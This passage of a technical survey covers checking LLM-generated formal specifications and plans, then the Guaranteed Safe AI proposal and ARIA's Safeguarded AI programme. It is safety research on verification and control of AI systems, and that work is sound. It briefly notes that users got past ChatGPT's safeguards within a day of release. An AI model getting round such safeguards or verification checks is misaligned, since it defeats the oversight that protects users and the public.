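Rosa and colleagues measure separately whether a problem file is accepted and whether it is faithful. Their system accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain file, leads to a plan that the validator VAL confirms, and passes a check by a language model acting as critic. With GPT-5.5 and no example, the system accepted all 59 files, but four differed in meaning from the reference. In a manual review of 24 outputs, the critic based on GPT-4.1-mini accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) addresses the same gap between acceptance and faithfulness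 by training one model as writer, judge and editor.

Accepting only files that lead to a plan can also push a language model towards an inaccurate translation. When the tape drive is offline, the disk task has no safe plan, so a faithful translation has none either, and a system like this will always reject it. The system's repair prompt asks for a problem that is both faithful and "solvable by a planner". The model cannot meet both requirements here, so it may wrongly list the drive as online. Repair can make files less accurate. In three other domains, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 66.7 to 56.7 per cent after repair.

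### Checking a translation

An equivalence test like Planetarium's needs a correct reference translation. A new rule doesn't have one yet, so developers use checks that work without a reference.

Some mistakes are visible in the formula itself. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a program rejects policies that contain syntax errors or have no effect. A language model then compares the remaining policies with the original instructions. The loose constraint would pass the program's check because it forbids some plans.

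People can also review the result, as the developers of Soteria did when they corrected its rules. Reading formulas is slow and requires training, so test cases help. The workflow in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) lets the user review the generated specification and can generate tests, along with proofs that the specification agrees with them. The paper warns that this is not an end-to-end proof about the original program, since nobody has proved all the translations correct. Tests also catch only what they cover, so tests for the disk rule would have to include a backup of the wrong file.

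Saha and colleagues' system can find such a case automatically. It has several language models write a formula, turns each formula into an automaton, and computes sequences of events that one automaton accepts and another rejects. For the intended and loose constraints, one such sequence is "back up `notes`, delete `paper`". A user who knows no logic could reject that sequence at a glance. But if every model makes the same mistake, the formulas agree and the system finds no such sequence.

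A simulator can be used to test an action model. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 711 problems that runs the plans from a generated model in a separate executable environment. Such a test can reveal a lost file only if the environment tracks files.

Another check is round-trip translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English without seeing the original, and formalize that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. According to a separate model that compares the meaning of English sentences, rules that failed the equivalence check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed.

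Agreement doesn't prove that the formula is right. The loose constraint might be translated into English as "No file may be missing unless some file has a backup", which translates back into the same loose constraint. If the formulas disagree, the original may still be correct, because a later translation may have introduced the mistake. The English version is perhaps the most useful result, since a user who reads "some file" may notice the problem.

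### Erring in the safe direction

These checks treat every difference in meaning as an error, but a constraint that is too strict doesn't endanger any files. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses this asymmetry. A formula that a system enforces only has to be *sufficient* for what the user meant, so everything it allows is acceptable. A formula that a system relies on as a fact must be *necessary*, meaning it claims no more than the user's statement guarantees. A planner's constraint may therefore be stricter than intended, and its model may include outcomes that never happen, which is the over-approximation condition again.

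Their method collects candidate formulas from a language model and has a solver order them by strength. The disk constraints form a chain, since the strict one implies the intended one, which implies the loose one. The search starts with the strongest candidate, provided that a language model judges it sufficient, and moves to a weaker one only if the extra cases that it allows are acceptable:

1. From strict to intended, the extra cases are those in which every missing file has a backup but some file still on the disk has none. These comply with the user's rule, so the search moves on.
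2. From intended to loose, the extra cases are those in which a missing file has no backup but another file does. These break the rule, so the search stops at the intended constraint.

A language model answers these questions and may get them wrong. If it wrongly rejects the step to the intended constraint, the agent makes an unnecessary backup of `notes`. If it wrongly accepts the step to the loose constraint, the agent may destroy `paper`. Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe to enforce as long as every "yes" is correct, no matter how many correct steps the model rejects or how poor the candidates are.

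The method was tested on security rules for Amazon's cloud services, and experts judged its choice safe in all 20 cases. Picking the largest group of equivalent formulas was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases, which can happen when most candidates share a misreading. When the same language model judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, its choice was also unsafe in 25 per cent of cases, and it rejected every candidate in another 30 per cent. For a further 152 rules, people inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged as suspicious. They confirmed three as unsafe, but there may be more among the rest.

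### Guaranteed Safe AI

A disk agent needs a few fluents and one constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same kind of guarantee for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They don't think testing is enough for such systems. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, for example, despite months of evaluation. They cite civil engineering as a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers later used a deeper theory of structures to bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

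A *guaranteed safe* system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee from three components:

| Component | For the disk agent | In the general proposal |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Two actions and an initial state | One or more models of every future effect that matters to the specification, conservatively over-approximated where feasible |
| Safety specification | Every original file exists or has a backup | A mathematical description of acceptable effects and risks, ideally settled by collective deliberation |
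| Verifier | A planner or validator that checks each state | A proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to one with more computation |

One version of this guarantee is easy to write down. Let 𝓜 be the set of world models that might be right, φ the safety specification and p the acceptable risk. The verifier then shows that

for every M in 𝓜, the probability in M that a run violates φ is at most p

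The planner's guarantee is the special case with a single deterministic model, φ equal to the constraint C, and p = 0. The robust shields with uncertainty sets are another case, with many models and p above zero. As with the planner's proof, the guarantee doesn't apply if the real world behaves like none of the models in 𝓜. As with a validator, it doesn't matter how the AI system produced its output.

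Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models with a proof that they correctly summarize the laws of physics are at level 4. A system may use a higher-level model for its own hardware than for the people around it. They rank specifications on a similar scale. A plain-language rule that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2. A specification that AI assembles from parts reaches level 5 if people have audited every part, so the checks on translations also matter here.

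### Can anyone model enough of the world?

To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Suppose a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if the errors are independent, or at least 1 − nε (the union bound) if they may depend on one another. This works only for uncertainties that the modeler has thought of, because ε doesn't include effects that nobody considered.

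They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, its world can be modeled well enough. This is less convincing, because an agent only has to predict what happens along one route to its goal, and it can choose a route that it understands. A safety proof has to cover every route.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a good reason to write models down. But it doesn't show that the models will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee, or that anyone can give such a guarantee for every system.

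People are especially hard to model. An accurate model of human behavior might be a general AI system, which nobody could audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the actions each person might take and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. As with the event `erase_copy(f)`, a set that is too broad would rule out every useful plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws, so even a complete theory of physics would not be enough to predict toxicity. A planner with such a theory would have a perfect action model but would still lack the initial state.

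### Can anyone define harm, and prove its absence?

A specification can be simple when the task is narrow. Engineers already write formal rules that keep drones inside a region or robots away from obstacles. It is much harder to formally specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would instead require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

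Dalrymple and colleagues propose substitutes that are easier to define. For a system that searches for new medicines, the specification might limit how dangerous the molecules it finds can be. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. A substitute can fail as the disk constraint did when it protected the files but not their contents.

The remaining objection is that proofs may be infeasible at this scale. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs. They expect AI to make proving theorems much easier, and they accept a bound on the probability of a violation where a full proof is infeasible. Progress in AI helps most with this objection, because a program can check a proof whatever its source but cannot check in the same way whether a specification captures what people meant.

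### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas so far may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed, in its original thesis from early 2024, to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme called off the selection of a team for its machine-learning strand, which was to develop the AI capabilities that the approach needs. ARIA (2025) reports that the programme's leaders thought they would probably have selected nobody. After seeing the last four or five frontier models, they were also convinced that many of these capabilities would soon arrive without the strand.

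Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's leadership update on *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is shifting toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and plans to turn its tools into open infrastructure. The programme's project list includes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in production use. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

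These are sensible places to start because a program's source code already determines much of what the program does. Nobody has anything comparable for a city or a human body. A proof about a phone's code still requires a correct description of the libraries and hardware that the code relies on, and a specification of what an attacker must not be able to do.
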